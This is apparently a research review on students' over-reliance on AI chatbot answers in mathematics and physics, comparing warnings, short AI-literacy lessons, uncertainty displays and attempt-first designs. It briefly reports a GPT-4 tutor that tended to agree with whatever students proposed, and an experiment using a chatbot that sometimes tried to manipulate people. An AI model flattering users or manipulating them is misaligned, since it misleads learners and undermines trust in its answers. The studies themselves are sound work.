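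On the easiest question, about cylinders rolling down a slope, students rated the correct explanation 4.0 for scientific accuracy. The reported averages imply an accuracy rating of about 2.1 for the three ChatGPT explanations, even though students rated their language about 3.6. So students did not simply judge accuracy by how well an explanation was written.

Students also estimated how many points they would have earned on each question in an exam. On the two easier questions, those who expected more points saw a larger difference in accuracy between the correct explanation and ChatGPT's. This pattern did not appear on the hardest question, perhaps because few students knew the topic well. Expected points are an imperfect measure of knowledge, since students often overestimate themselves.

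The hardest question was why paper scraps collect in the middle of the bottom of a glass after someone stirs the water. Friction slows the water near the bottom, and the resulting flow towards the center carries the scraps along. One ChatGPT answer attributed the effect to buoyancy and a "natural balancing of the currents", which doesn't explain why the scraps end up in the middle. Dahlkemper and colleagues write in their abstract that students rated this answer just as good as the correct one, but their own test showed that students rated it significantly lower for accuracy.

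Ratings of an explanation's language and accuracy were correlated (between 0.45 and 0.60). Dahlkemper and colleagues conclude that good language makes an explanation seem more accurate. Believing an explanation is accurate could also raise its language rating, because that rating included how understandable the explanation was, and students may find an explanation clearer when they believe it is correct.

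### Whether an AI label changes the verdict

Mathematicians say they judge a proof separately from its author. According to Selden and Selden, they may believe a theorem because a respected colleague announced it but still read the proof as if the theorem were in doubt. In practice, they do use other people's judgment. In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) list three ways they read proofs: relying on the authority of mathematicians who have already read the proof, going line by line, and dividing the proof into larger parts. A student reading a proof that a chatbot has just written has no earlier readers to rely on, as mathematicians usually do with a published proof.

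Students are used to reading proofs from textbooks and instructors to understand them, because they reasonably assume the proofs are correct. If they read a chatbot's proof the same way, they may try to make sense of a faulty line instead of asking whether it is true. Labeling the proof as AI-generated might make them more careful, or it might reassure those who think the chatbot is better at mathematics than they are.

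Olson and Schwartz (2025) surveyed students on whether knowing that ChatGPT wrote an argument changes how valid it seems, but the abstract of their talk gives no results. The German survey can't answer the question because every explanation had the same label. Dahlkemper and colleagues propose a version that would randomly assign labels such as "textbook" and "ChatGPT". If it included both valid and invalid proofs, it could show whether a label changes how readily students accept a proof, how well they tell valid proofs from invalid ones, or both.

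### Needing the lesson in order to check it

Students often ask a chatbot for a proof because they have not yet mastered the topic. To check whether each step is justified, they often need the facts they are trying to learn. For example, a student who does not know that the extreme value theorem requires a closed interval may not notice when a proof applies it to an open one. Checking is therefore hardest for the students who most need the explanation.

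The evidence on prior knowledge fits this account, from the pupils who judged a robot's arithmetic to the physics students in Germany. But students can sometimes find errors in proofs they couldn't have written. Checking a proof is usually easier than writing one, because the reader doesn't have to think of the right ideas at the right time. To notice that an argument proves the converse, a student mainly needs to compare its first and last lines with the theorem. To refute the false line about primes, a student only needs to try 9, although they have to doubt the line first.

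The interviews also suggest that students sometimes have the knowledge they need but don't use it. Nobody taught them new number theory between their first and final judgments, yet five more of the eight rejected the converse argument. They seem to have lacked a reason to look at the argument's overall structure.

Errors are harder to catch when they concern the subject itself. A student who knows no fluid mechanics can still notice that "natural balancing of the currents" is not a reason. But if the chatbot had given a specific, false reason, the student would have needed to know the physics or consult a reliable book to reject it. Asking a second chatbot may help, but a student who can't judge the proof may not be able to judge the second chatbot's objections either.

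### Should courses teach more proof reading?

Stylianides and Stylianides (2024), in *Important mathematical competences for students in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, distinguish between constructing a proof, understanding a proof, and evaluating whether an argument is a proof. Research has concentrated on construction. When a chatbot constructs the proof, the student still has to understand and evaluate it.

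In one example, ChatGPT was asked to prove the Pythagorean theorem by mathematical induction, which proves a statement for the number 1 and then shows that if it holds for one whole number, it holds for the next. ChatGPT attempted the proof by building a series of right triangles, lengthening one side in steps while keeping the other fixed. Even without other errors, such a series would leave out most right triangles, because their sides can have any positive length. When asked about its first case, ChatGPT replied that its reasoning was circular and offered a new approach. It then treated triangles with decimal side lengths as no problem for the proof.

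Stylianides and Stylianides illustrate their argument with examples and did not test any students. They deliberately asked ChatGPT to use an unsuitable method, and they acknowledge that it is more likely to produce flawed arguments when given unusual requests. They also expect its proofs to improve dramatically. If all its proofs were correct, they write, evaluating them could become obsolete, but students would still have to understand the proofs to learn from them.

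Software can already do part of the checking. Proof checkers verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, and current models can write such proofs. But a checker only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the original question, which requires the same skill as noticing that an argument proves the converse of the claim.

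A more serious difficulty is that reading and writing proofs may not be separate skills. Stylianides and Stylianides see little or no role for writing proofs when a student's chatbot does it, although they don't want courses to drop it. Selden and Selden point out that readers often have to construct small proofs to fill gaps. In their interviews, only the two students who had proved the theorem recognized the converse. But writing a proof did not always help. One of these two had made a false start and later thought another argument contained the same mistake, when it did not. Interviews with only eight students can't show whether practice in writing proofs makes students better at checking them, but a course that cut back on writing to make room for reading might weaken both skills.

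## Warnings, short lessons about AI and answers that express uncertainty

The easiest response to over-reliance is to tell students that AI makes mistakes. Major chatbots already display this warning, and a short lesson on how language models work and where they fail is easy to add to any course. Developers can also make a chatbot hedge its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". None of these measures requires students to check anything.

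A warning that appears with every answer contains no information about which answers are wrong. It may lower c, but it can raise d′ only if it leads students to read more carefully. A signal that appears mainly with wrong answers can raise d′ even if students read no more carefully, because it shows them which answers to doubt.

### A four-minute text about ChatGPT

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short lesson on 36 final-year high school students in Estonia. In October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned students to read either a full text about ChatGPT or only its opening, which described what ChatGPT is and what it does well. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text. It explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, gave advice on writing prompts, and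 listed weaknesses, with screenshots of failed arithmetic and invented facts. It also explained that wrong answers can sound confident and that ChatGPT can fail at a simple problem right after explaining a hard one.

The students then solved eight puzzles from the Kangaroo mathematics contest, written for seventh and eighth graders. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of GPT-4o's solution, and four of the eight solutions were wrong. Students said whether they would use the solution and, if not, chose from four other answers.

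In one puzzle, Emma, Ivi, Rita and Siiri are 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old in some order. Siiri's and Emma's ages add up to a multiple of 5, and so do Siiri's and Rita's. The task is to find the sum of Siiri's and Ivi's ages. The only pairs that add up to a multiple of 5 are 3 + 12 and 8 + 12, so Siiri is 12, Ivi is 14 and the answer is 26. ChatGPT made Siiri 14 and gave one of the others an age of 6, which is not on the list, then changed it to 8 without explanation. This made the two sums 26 and 22, which are not multiples of 5. Of the 36 students, 21 accepted the solution. In another solution, which 19 students accepted, an object weighed −200 grams.

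| | Full text (19 students) | Opening only (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| False rejection rate | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| d′ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| c | 0.15 | 0.51 |

The difference in false rejection was statistically significant, but the difference in false acceptance could easily be due to chance. Puppart and Aru did not calculate d′ or c, so the values in the table are rough estimates from the group averages of a small sample, and the fall in d′ could also be due to chance. These estimates suggest that the text made students readier to reject ChatGPT's answers, but do not show that it made them better at telling right from wrong. Students who read the full text made the right choice about ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

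The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from the text. The standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in false acceptance that runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru doubt that the text caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because aversion should have reduced false acceptance too. But false acceptance did fall slightly, and the interval includes a fall as large as the rise in false rejection, so aversion is still a possible explanation.

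Some students may have turned down correct answers without doubting them. Students were asked "Do you use ChatGPT's recommendation?", and one who wanted to solve the puzzle alone would have answered no. The full text ended with a reminder that ChatGPT is "not a replacement for thinking", which may have encouraged students to work alone.

Students who rejected a wrong answer often had not identified the error. Of the 69 times they rejected a wrong answer, they then chose the right one 22 times (32%). Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. On a puzzle about two people with inaccurate clocks, 18 students rejected ChatGPT's answer, but only one found the correct time.

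Puppart and Aru also found that students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers (a correlation of −0.41), and they attribute over-reliance partly to fast thinking. But slower students also rejected more correct answers (0.35), so they may just have been more inclined to reject any answer, perhaps because they were working on the puzzle themselves.

The text recommended asking ChatGPT the same question several times, asking it for step-by-step reasoning and looking facts up elsewhere. The experiment tested whether knowing about ChatGPT's weaknesses helps someone judge a finished solution. It didn't test most of the advice, because students who had only a screenshot couldn't ask ChatGPT anything. Students who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, perhaps because many already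 knew about them.

Other short texts have had better results in two experiments cited by Puppart and Aru. In Morrill and Noetel's experiment, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In Chiang and Yin's, people relied less on a model's wrong advice after reading that it performs worse on unfamiliar data. That text described when the model was likely to fail, which a general warning does not do.

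### What indiscriminate doubt costs

Half of the answers in the Estonian experiment were wrong. At that error rate, doubting answers helps students even when they can barely tell which ones are wrong. Across both groups, students rejected 47.9% of the wrong answers and 28.5% of the correct ones. The following table applies these rejection rates to chatbots that make fewer errors.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers rejected per 1,000 | Correct answers rejected per 1,000 | Share of rejections that are justified |
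|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 240 | 142 | 63% |
| 10% | 48 | 256 | 16% |
| 2% | 10 | 279 | 3% |

With a chatbot that is wrong once in fifty answers, students would throw away 29 correct answers for every error they caught. The extra doubt that came with the full text looks worse still. Students who read it rejected 7.2 percentage points more of the wrong answers and 17.7 points more of the correct ones. At one error in fifty, that amounts to about 120 additional correct answers rejected for each additional error caught. (The 7.2 points are uncertain, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.)

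A student who distrusts a correct proof and works out another spends time but may learn more than by accepting it. Rejecting a correct answer does more harm when the student replaces it with a wrong one or gives up on the problem. In the Estonian experiment, a student who rejected a correct answer always ended up with a wrong one, because the remaining options were all incorrect.

The table also assumes that students would keep rejecting answers at the same rates as errors became rarer, which is unlikely. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more failures used it less. Experience with a reliable chatbot would therefore probably undo some of the doubt that a warning creates. Surprisingly, failures on easy tasks did not reduce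 use significantly more than failures on hard ones, so people did not seem to treat elementary mistakes as a worse sign.

### Warnings that appear with every answer

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the standard warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three invented cases and chose between two diagnoses. They then saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. In a randomly chosen half of the experiment, the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" appeared prominently with the explanation.

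Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly reduce their trust further. The result is less precise than the title implies, because the confidence interval allows for the warning having roughly halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The researchers also wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so changing a diagnosis was not necessarily a mistake, and the experiment measured how much students took advice rather than how often they accepted errors.

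Students in the group without the warning had probably seen the same line many times while using ChatGPT, so an experiment like this can show only the effect of one more reminder. Among students who kept their diagnosis, those given the warning were somewhat more likely to explain why they disagreed with ChatGPT (60% versus 51%), though this difference could be due to chance.

A disclaimer inside the answer may be harder to ignore. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested one with 199 students in a databases course at a Canadian university. The students answered a difficult question with several possible correct options, then could revise their answer with help from a GPT-4 tutor chatbot. For some randomly chosen students, the chatbot ended its replies with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

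The researchers had not planned for the chatbot to be wrong, but its help on this question was poor, partly because it tended to agree with whatever students proposed and "None of these" was one of the options. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 when they revised their answers, yet became almost a point more confident on a seven-point scale. Those who saw the disclaimer lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for those who didn't, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The disclaimer group also changed slightly fewer of their selected options, but that could easily be chance. The clearest difference was in the length of their messages to the chatbot, which averaged 26 words instead of 22, perhaps because they explained more of their own thinking.

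Bo and colleagues recommend disclaimers as a low-effort way to reduce over-reliance, but note that the effect may wear off. They measured it on a question where the chatbot's help did more harm than good on average, so a student who ignored the chatbot completely would have lost nothing. The disclaimer may have helped students spot bad advice, or it may have made them less willing to take any advice, as the Estonian text seems to have done. To find out which, the researchers would have needed a second question on which the chatbot was right. In another experiment that Puppart and Aru cite, by Bo, Wan and Anderson, reminders to verify the AI's information reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which is some evidence for the first explanation.

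Many of the Canadian students did not want to do the checking themselves. They asked for citations to course material, accuracy statistics or their instructor's approval. One wanted a guarantee that "any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". A disclaimer instead leaves the student responsible for errors without making them easier to find.

Warnings can also change behavior in ways that have little to do with catching errors. Nagashima and colleagues studied 252 seventh graders in Tokyo who were practicing systems of linear equations with tutoring software, in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. Some students, chosen at random, saw a message saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others saw a message asking them only to read the guidance carefully. Each message appeared three times, once with each new solution method.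 The researchers had written all the hints in advance, and none contained an error.

Surprisingly, students who had been warned about the adviser asked for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that these students may have wanted further hints to check the earlier ones, or that the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. Another possibility is that some clicked through the hints just to get to the answer. Error rates and time spent on each step didn't differ significantly between the groups, and class cancellations kept many students from taking the final test. Because Maddox never made a mistake, the experiment can't show whether the warning would have helped students catch one.

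In the follow-up to their statistics study, Li and colleagues had one version of the chatbot express uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed, and the researchers mention the problem of learners who stop using the chatbot. The constant hedging may also have put learners off correct answers, which would explain the mixed effects. It applied equally to every step, whereas the shorter answers in the same study helped learners detect faulty logic.

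### Signals that depend on the answer

A warning would be far more useful if it appeared mainly when the chatbot was wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets one in fifty answers wrong, and marks as uncertain 70% of its wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones. In 1,000 answers, it would mark 14 of the 20 wrong ones and 49 of the 980 correct ones. About 22% of the marked answers would be wrong, compared with 2% of all answers.

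This changes which checks are worth the effort. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a check finds half of the errors and an accepted error wastes an hour of work. If every answer carries the same warning, each is worth up to 36 seconds of checking. If the chatbot marks its answers as described above, a marked answer is worth almost seven minutes of checking and an unmarked one about 12 seconds. Students could then concentrate on the 63 marked answers instead of all 1,000, but if they checked only those, they would miss the six unmarked errors.

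Some evidence suggests that hedged language could work. In research led by cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, but wording that conveyed uncertainty could help them judge it better (UC Irvine, 2025). Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such wording in an experiment with 404 people who answered medical questions. Answers beginning "I'm not sure, but" made people rely less on the model when it was wrong, while impersonal phrases such as "There is uncertainty, but" had a weaker effect.

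These benefits depend on the chatbot hedging when its answer is likely to be wrong. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the context of the conversation and the subject strongly influence how five commercial models express uncertainty. A student may therefore see a hedge because of how the question came up rather than because the answer is likely to be wrong.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested several ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. The analysis covered 192 American adults with a university degree and no medical job. Each received eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information, while others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the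 words with the highest uncertainty. All could follow links or search the web before deciding.

| Uncertainty shown | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 83% | 0.9 |
| Score for the whole answer | 55% | 77% | 0.6 |
| Score for each reasoning step | 52% | 82% | 0.9 |
| Shading on individual words | 57% | 89% | 1.0 |

The d′ values come from percentages produced by the researchers' statistical model. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference between the displays in how well participants told correct answers from wrong ones, or in how accurate participants' final answers were. But word-level shading made participants agree with the AI significantly more often overall.

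The shading may not have helped because it showed how predictable each word was, which is not the same as whether the statement was true. If the model gave a word a probability of 0.8 when writing it, the word's uncertainty score was 0.2. A word in a true sentence can get a high uncertainty score because a synonym was almost as likely, and a false sentence can have low scores throughout. In the circular lattice proof, for example, the gap was in the step introduced by "Thus", a word that would probably get a low uncertainty score.

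Scores for each reasoning step reduced outside checking in this experiment, although they might seem ideal for mathematics, where readers need to find the faulty line. Participants who saw the scores clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for participants who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without other sources, but it did not improve their judgments.

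Doubting an AI answer, checking it and rejecting it are separate, and a warning or similar cue can affect one without affecting the others. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, therefore lists whether each experiment on such cues measured skepticism, verification or reliance. In the medical experiment, participants who saw step-level scores became less confident in their own answers and verified less, but accepted about as many wrong answers as participants who saw no scores.

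The results don't show that accurate signals would fail. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers on which the model's uncertainty was informative, because models are often overconfident when wrong. They also balanced the questions by both the model's uncertainty and its correctness, so a high uncertainty score may not have helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones. A better test would use a signal of known accuracy. Some current models already provide one useful signal when they say that they could not find a proof, as GPT-6 Astra did for many of the false statements in BrokenArXiv.

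### Teaching people where a model fails

A teacher could describe a chatbot's weak spots if the chatbot does not mark them itself. A rule such as "don't trust it with combinatorics" gives students a reason to doubt its answers to some problems and not others. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used software to find types of question on which a model often failed, then taught people a description of each type. The training improved people's accuracy when they classified images with the help of a vision model, but not when they answered exam questions with GPT-3.5.

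Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. A pattern is worth teaching, they argue, if it accounts for many of the model's errors and if the model fails often enough where the pattern applies. They measure this with two ratios:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all of the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

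They count a model as failing often enough for a warning if its error ratio, wrong answers divided by correct ones, is at least 0.5, which means it is wrong at least a third of the time. A tip to distrust o4-mini on physics problems with images would not qualify, because the model solved 79% of them in Bralin and Rebello's test, an error ratio of 0.27. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 27% of the combinatorics problems in QEDBENCH, a ratio of 2.7, so a warning about that subject would qualify.

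Stringham and colleagues applied the test to MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they require. GPT-3.5 had five weak skills worth warning people about, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, covering 11.2%. A student who learned that one weak skill would still have no warning for almost 90% of GPT-4o's errors, although a shorter list is easier to remember. These lessons also go out of date whenever a new model replaces the old one.

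The 2023 experiment's method for automatically describing failure patterns recovered the known ones only moderately well, and participants may have learned rules that were too vague or wrong. Showing GPT-4o the failed problems and asking what they had in common often worked better.

Stringham and colleagues then repeated the teaching experiment, this time measuring whether people could predict when the AI would fail rather than whether they got more questions right with its help. People's scores may not improve even when they know that a model is bad at a topic, because they may have no better answer of their own. The 20 participants, doctoral students in language technology and their friends, judged 20 questions, studied the descriptions and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations).

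The gain was uneven across subjects. Accuracy in predicting GPT-3.5's performance rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics questions, but fell from 50% to 31% on statistics and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think that participants applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. A student who has learned to distrust a chatbot's answers to word problems has the same difficulty deciding which problems count as word problems. The study also had no group that judged the questions twice without teaching in between, so some of the improvement may have come from judging them a second time.

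### Longer lessons with practice

People can still be misled by AI errors after more instruction. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions. About 70% of the physicians consulted the suggestions, and those whose suggestions contained errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

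*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and fail, much as in the Estonian text, but they also practiced. They discussed flawed answers together, predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, and revised the prompt or asked follow-up questions if the answer was inadequate.

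Two days later, 76 students from the workshop and 40 who had not attended it solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which students could use or replace with their own. Half of the suggested prompts left out information that the chatbot needed. Students from the workshop accepted 51.5% of these incomplete prompts, while the other students accepted 66.7%. After accepting one, workshop students asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 versus 10.3 out of 20).

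Unlike the Estonian students, they did not become much more suspicious of good material. They accepted 74.4% of the complete prompts, compared with 79.2% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their d′ for telling complete prompts from incomplete ones was 0.53, compared with 0.28 in the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant either. These results are also about prompts, and noticing that a question lacks information is a different skill from noticing that a proof has a gap.

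Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. They also had to leave out 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. If the workshop did cause the improvement, the practice may have mattered more than the explanations, since workshop students differed from the others mainly in what they did after an unsatisfactory answer. An experiment could test this by giving one group only the explanations and another both the explanations and the practice.

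## Requiring students to attempt the problem first

A teacher or a tool can require students to work on a problem before they see the AI's solution. This is stricter than a warning, which leaves students free to read the solution and move on. The teacher might collect a page of each student's work at the start of a session, or the tool might hide the chatbot's answer until the student has entered their own answer.

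A student might ask a chatbot whether every continuous function on the open interval from 0 to 1 is bounded, and receive a plausible proof that it is. If the student had first spent a few minutes sketching graphs, they might have thought of 1/x and known that the proof contained a mistake before looking for it. A student who finds no counterexample may still notice that the difficulty lies near the endpoints, and read that part of the proof more carefully. People also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring, and a student who reads the chatbot's proof first starts from its conclusion.

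Most experiments on AI advice can't test whether answering first reduces over-reliance, because they collect a first answer from every participant to measure reliance. A test has to compare people who answer first with people who don't.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept advice. Doctors were already using versions of it, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Their participants, 199 online crowd workers, looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested what to replace, but in a quarter of the pictures it missed the main source of carbohydrates.

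In one forcing design, participants made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they had to click a button to see it. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The table covers participants' choices of which ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
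|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but participants still did much worse on these pictures than people who had no AI. Accuracy over all the pictures was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). This implies that when the AI was right, participants with forcing chose correctly slightly less often, about 67% of the time instead of 72%. A rough calculation from these percentages gives a d′ of 0.5 with forcing and 0.2 without, so forcing may have made participants slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, as well as more willing to reject suggestions in general.

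The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a simple delay. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. A required attempt might likewise be most helpful to students who would have thought about the problem anyway.

In a later experiment, Vejandla and colleagues tested three forcing designs with 373 participants who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. According to Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, the designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less. Perhaps extra thought helps only when it can uncover information that settles the answer. A second look at a picture of a meal may reveal the bread, but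 rereading a case description may not show whether a patient will become violent.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 people and a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them. Warnings at the moment of manipulation cut the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 72% to 54%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the share was 63%, which did not differ significantly from either figure.

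The clearest test of answering first is *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image, and eight saw it only after recording their own. The results below are for the findings on which experts are most likely to agree (d′ and c come from the published accuracies).

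| | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI assessments rejected | 62% | 66% |
| Correct AI assessments rejected | 4% | 6% |
| d′ | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| c | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Radiologists who answered first rejected slightly more of the AI's assessments, both correct and incorrect, and were no better at telling the correct ones from the incorrect ones. The study had so few participants that answering first could still modestly improve or worsen this ability, measured by d′. Answering first added little time, since both groups spent about three minutes on each image.

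### Trainee teachers and a charged rod

*Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (Suárez and González, 2026) studied 20 trainee physics teachers in Montevideo who were taking an introductory electromagnetism course. Unlike the radiologists, who were experts and could diagnose every image without help, these students often could not solve the problem.

The class lasted two and a half hours. First, before anyone mentioned AI, students imagined looking over a classmate's solution and wrote down three features they would examine to decide whether it was valid. They mostly named points of physics and procedure, such as whether the equations applied, the diagram was right, and the units and sign made sense.

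For the next 75 minutes they worked in small groups on a problem about a straight rod of length L with a charge Q spread evenly along it. They had to find the electric field at a point a distance d from one end, measured at right angles to the rod. Each short piece of the rod contributes a little to the field, and adding up the contributions takes an integral. The component perpendicular to the rod comes out as

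E = kQ / (d√(L² + d²))

where k is a constant. The problem also asked about two extreme cases. Far from the rod, where d is much larger than L, the formula approaches kQ/d², the field of a single point charge. Very close to a long rod, it approaches kQ/(Ld).

Eight students solved the problem fully or in part. The other twelve reached no consistent result, mainly because they could not set up and evaluate the integrals. Each student then gave the problem to a chatbot, read its solution once, and judged it before discussing it with anyone. Seventeen students chose ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 mini, and three chose Gemini 3 Flash.

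| Student's own attempt | Accepted at once | Leaned towards accepting, but wanted to check something | Did not accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved fully or in part | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| No consistent result | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The two rows are similar, but the students gave different reasons. Those who had made progress checked signs, units and assumptions, and some compared the solution with their own. The twelve who had not made progress were cautious mainly because they could not follow the mathematics. One was unwilling to call the solution valid without understanding how the integrals worked, "because I do not know whether they are correct". Suárez and González therefore distinguish caution that comes from examining the physics from caution that comes from being unable to examine it.

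All 20 AI solutions were correct, so the activity can't be used to test whether attempting the problem first helps students catch errors. The only mistake a student could make in judging a solution was to reject a correct one. Four of the 20 students did not accept theirs, a false rejection rate of 20% if withholding acceptance counts as rejection. One of the four had made progress on the problem but did not accept the solution because the AI used "a vector approach" that differed from the one taught in class.

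The study also had no group that skipped the attempt. Some caution was to be expected, because the students had just spent 15 minutes on what makes a solution valid and the most favorable option was to accept the solution "right away" after one reading. Suárez and González add that students might have been more willing to accept the solution if the problem had been easier, and that a structured class does not show how students use AI on their own.

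The twelve who were stuck on the integrals could still have tested the AI's final formula in the two extreme cases, which takes only simple algebra. This test catches many errors but not all. The incorrect formula kQ/(d(L + d)) has the right units and gives the right result in both cases, but when d equals L, it gives a field about 30% too weak. An attempt alone also doesn't teach students what to look for. *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (Borse and Bralin, 2026) reports that in physics labs at Purdue University, groups whose only preparation was solving a related problem wrote critiques of an AI solution that were uncritical or based on misconceptions.

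### What students learn when they try first

The case for attempting first is stronger when the aim is learning. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had people practice high-school math problems and then take a test without help. In the first experiment, with about 1,200 participants, some had to attempt each practice problem before seeing the answer, and others attempted it only afterwards. Some saw just the correct answer, while others also saw an explanation from a language model. The explanations improved test scores in both orders, but they helped most when people had tried the problem first.

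In a second experiment, some explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who received these learned less than those who received correct explanations, but more than those who saw only the right answer. However, the tests measured only how much people learned, not whether they noticed the errors.

*Strategic genAI Use in Proving*, a poster at the American Educational Research Association's 2026 meeting, studies the same question with proofs. It compares undergraduates who tried to prove a statement before seeing an AI's proof with others who used the AI from the start. The first group revised their proofs more deeply and applied the ideas more flexibly elsewhere, while the second group saved time. The abstract gives no numbers for these differences and does not mention errors in the AI's proofs.

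Attempting a problem first does not always raise students' scores on an assignment. In *Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance*, Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues (2024) studied 145 students in a databases course who completed an assignment with randomly assigned guidance on using a chatbot built on GPT-3. Some were told to solve the problem first and then refine their answer with the chatbot. They averaged 57 out of 100 on the assignment, compared with 61 for the other students, and 56 on the related part of the final exam, compared with 55. These differences are small relative to their uncertainty. The students told to solve first pasted in the assignment question less often and asked for clarification more often.

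The researchers then gave 356 online participants four school-level mathematics questions and found no significant difference in scores between the kinds of guidance. Neither experiment recorded how often people accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot. The chatbot in the databases course also had instructions never to give the solution, so students had less to copy than with an ordinary chatbot.

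A tool can require students to submit an attempt before it gives feedback. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 students who used GPTutor in a proof course at Carnegie Mellon University. GPTutor had a chatbot that answered questions and a separate feedback page that accepted only written proofs and commented on particular passages. Both used OpenAI models from 2024. The researchers randomly chose which students received GPTutor early. While only those students had access, they scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the others, but they did no better on the next exam, which everyone took without AI.

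Among the 148 students with complete data, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot once everyone had access was associated with a score about three points lower on the next exam. Use of the feedback page showed no such association. Chen and colleagues recommend against using open-ended chatbots as tutors and suggest tools that respond to a student's attempt.

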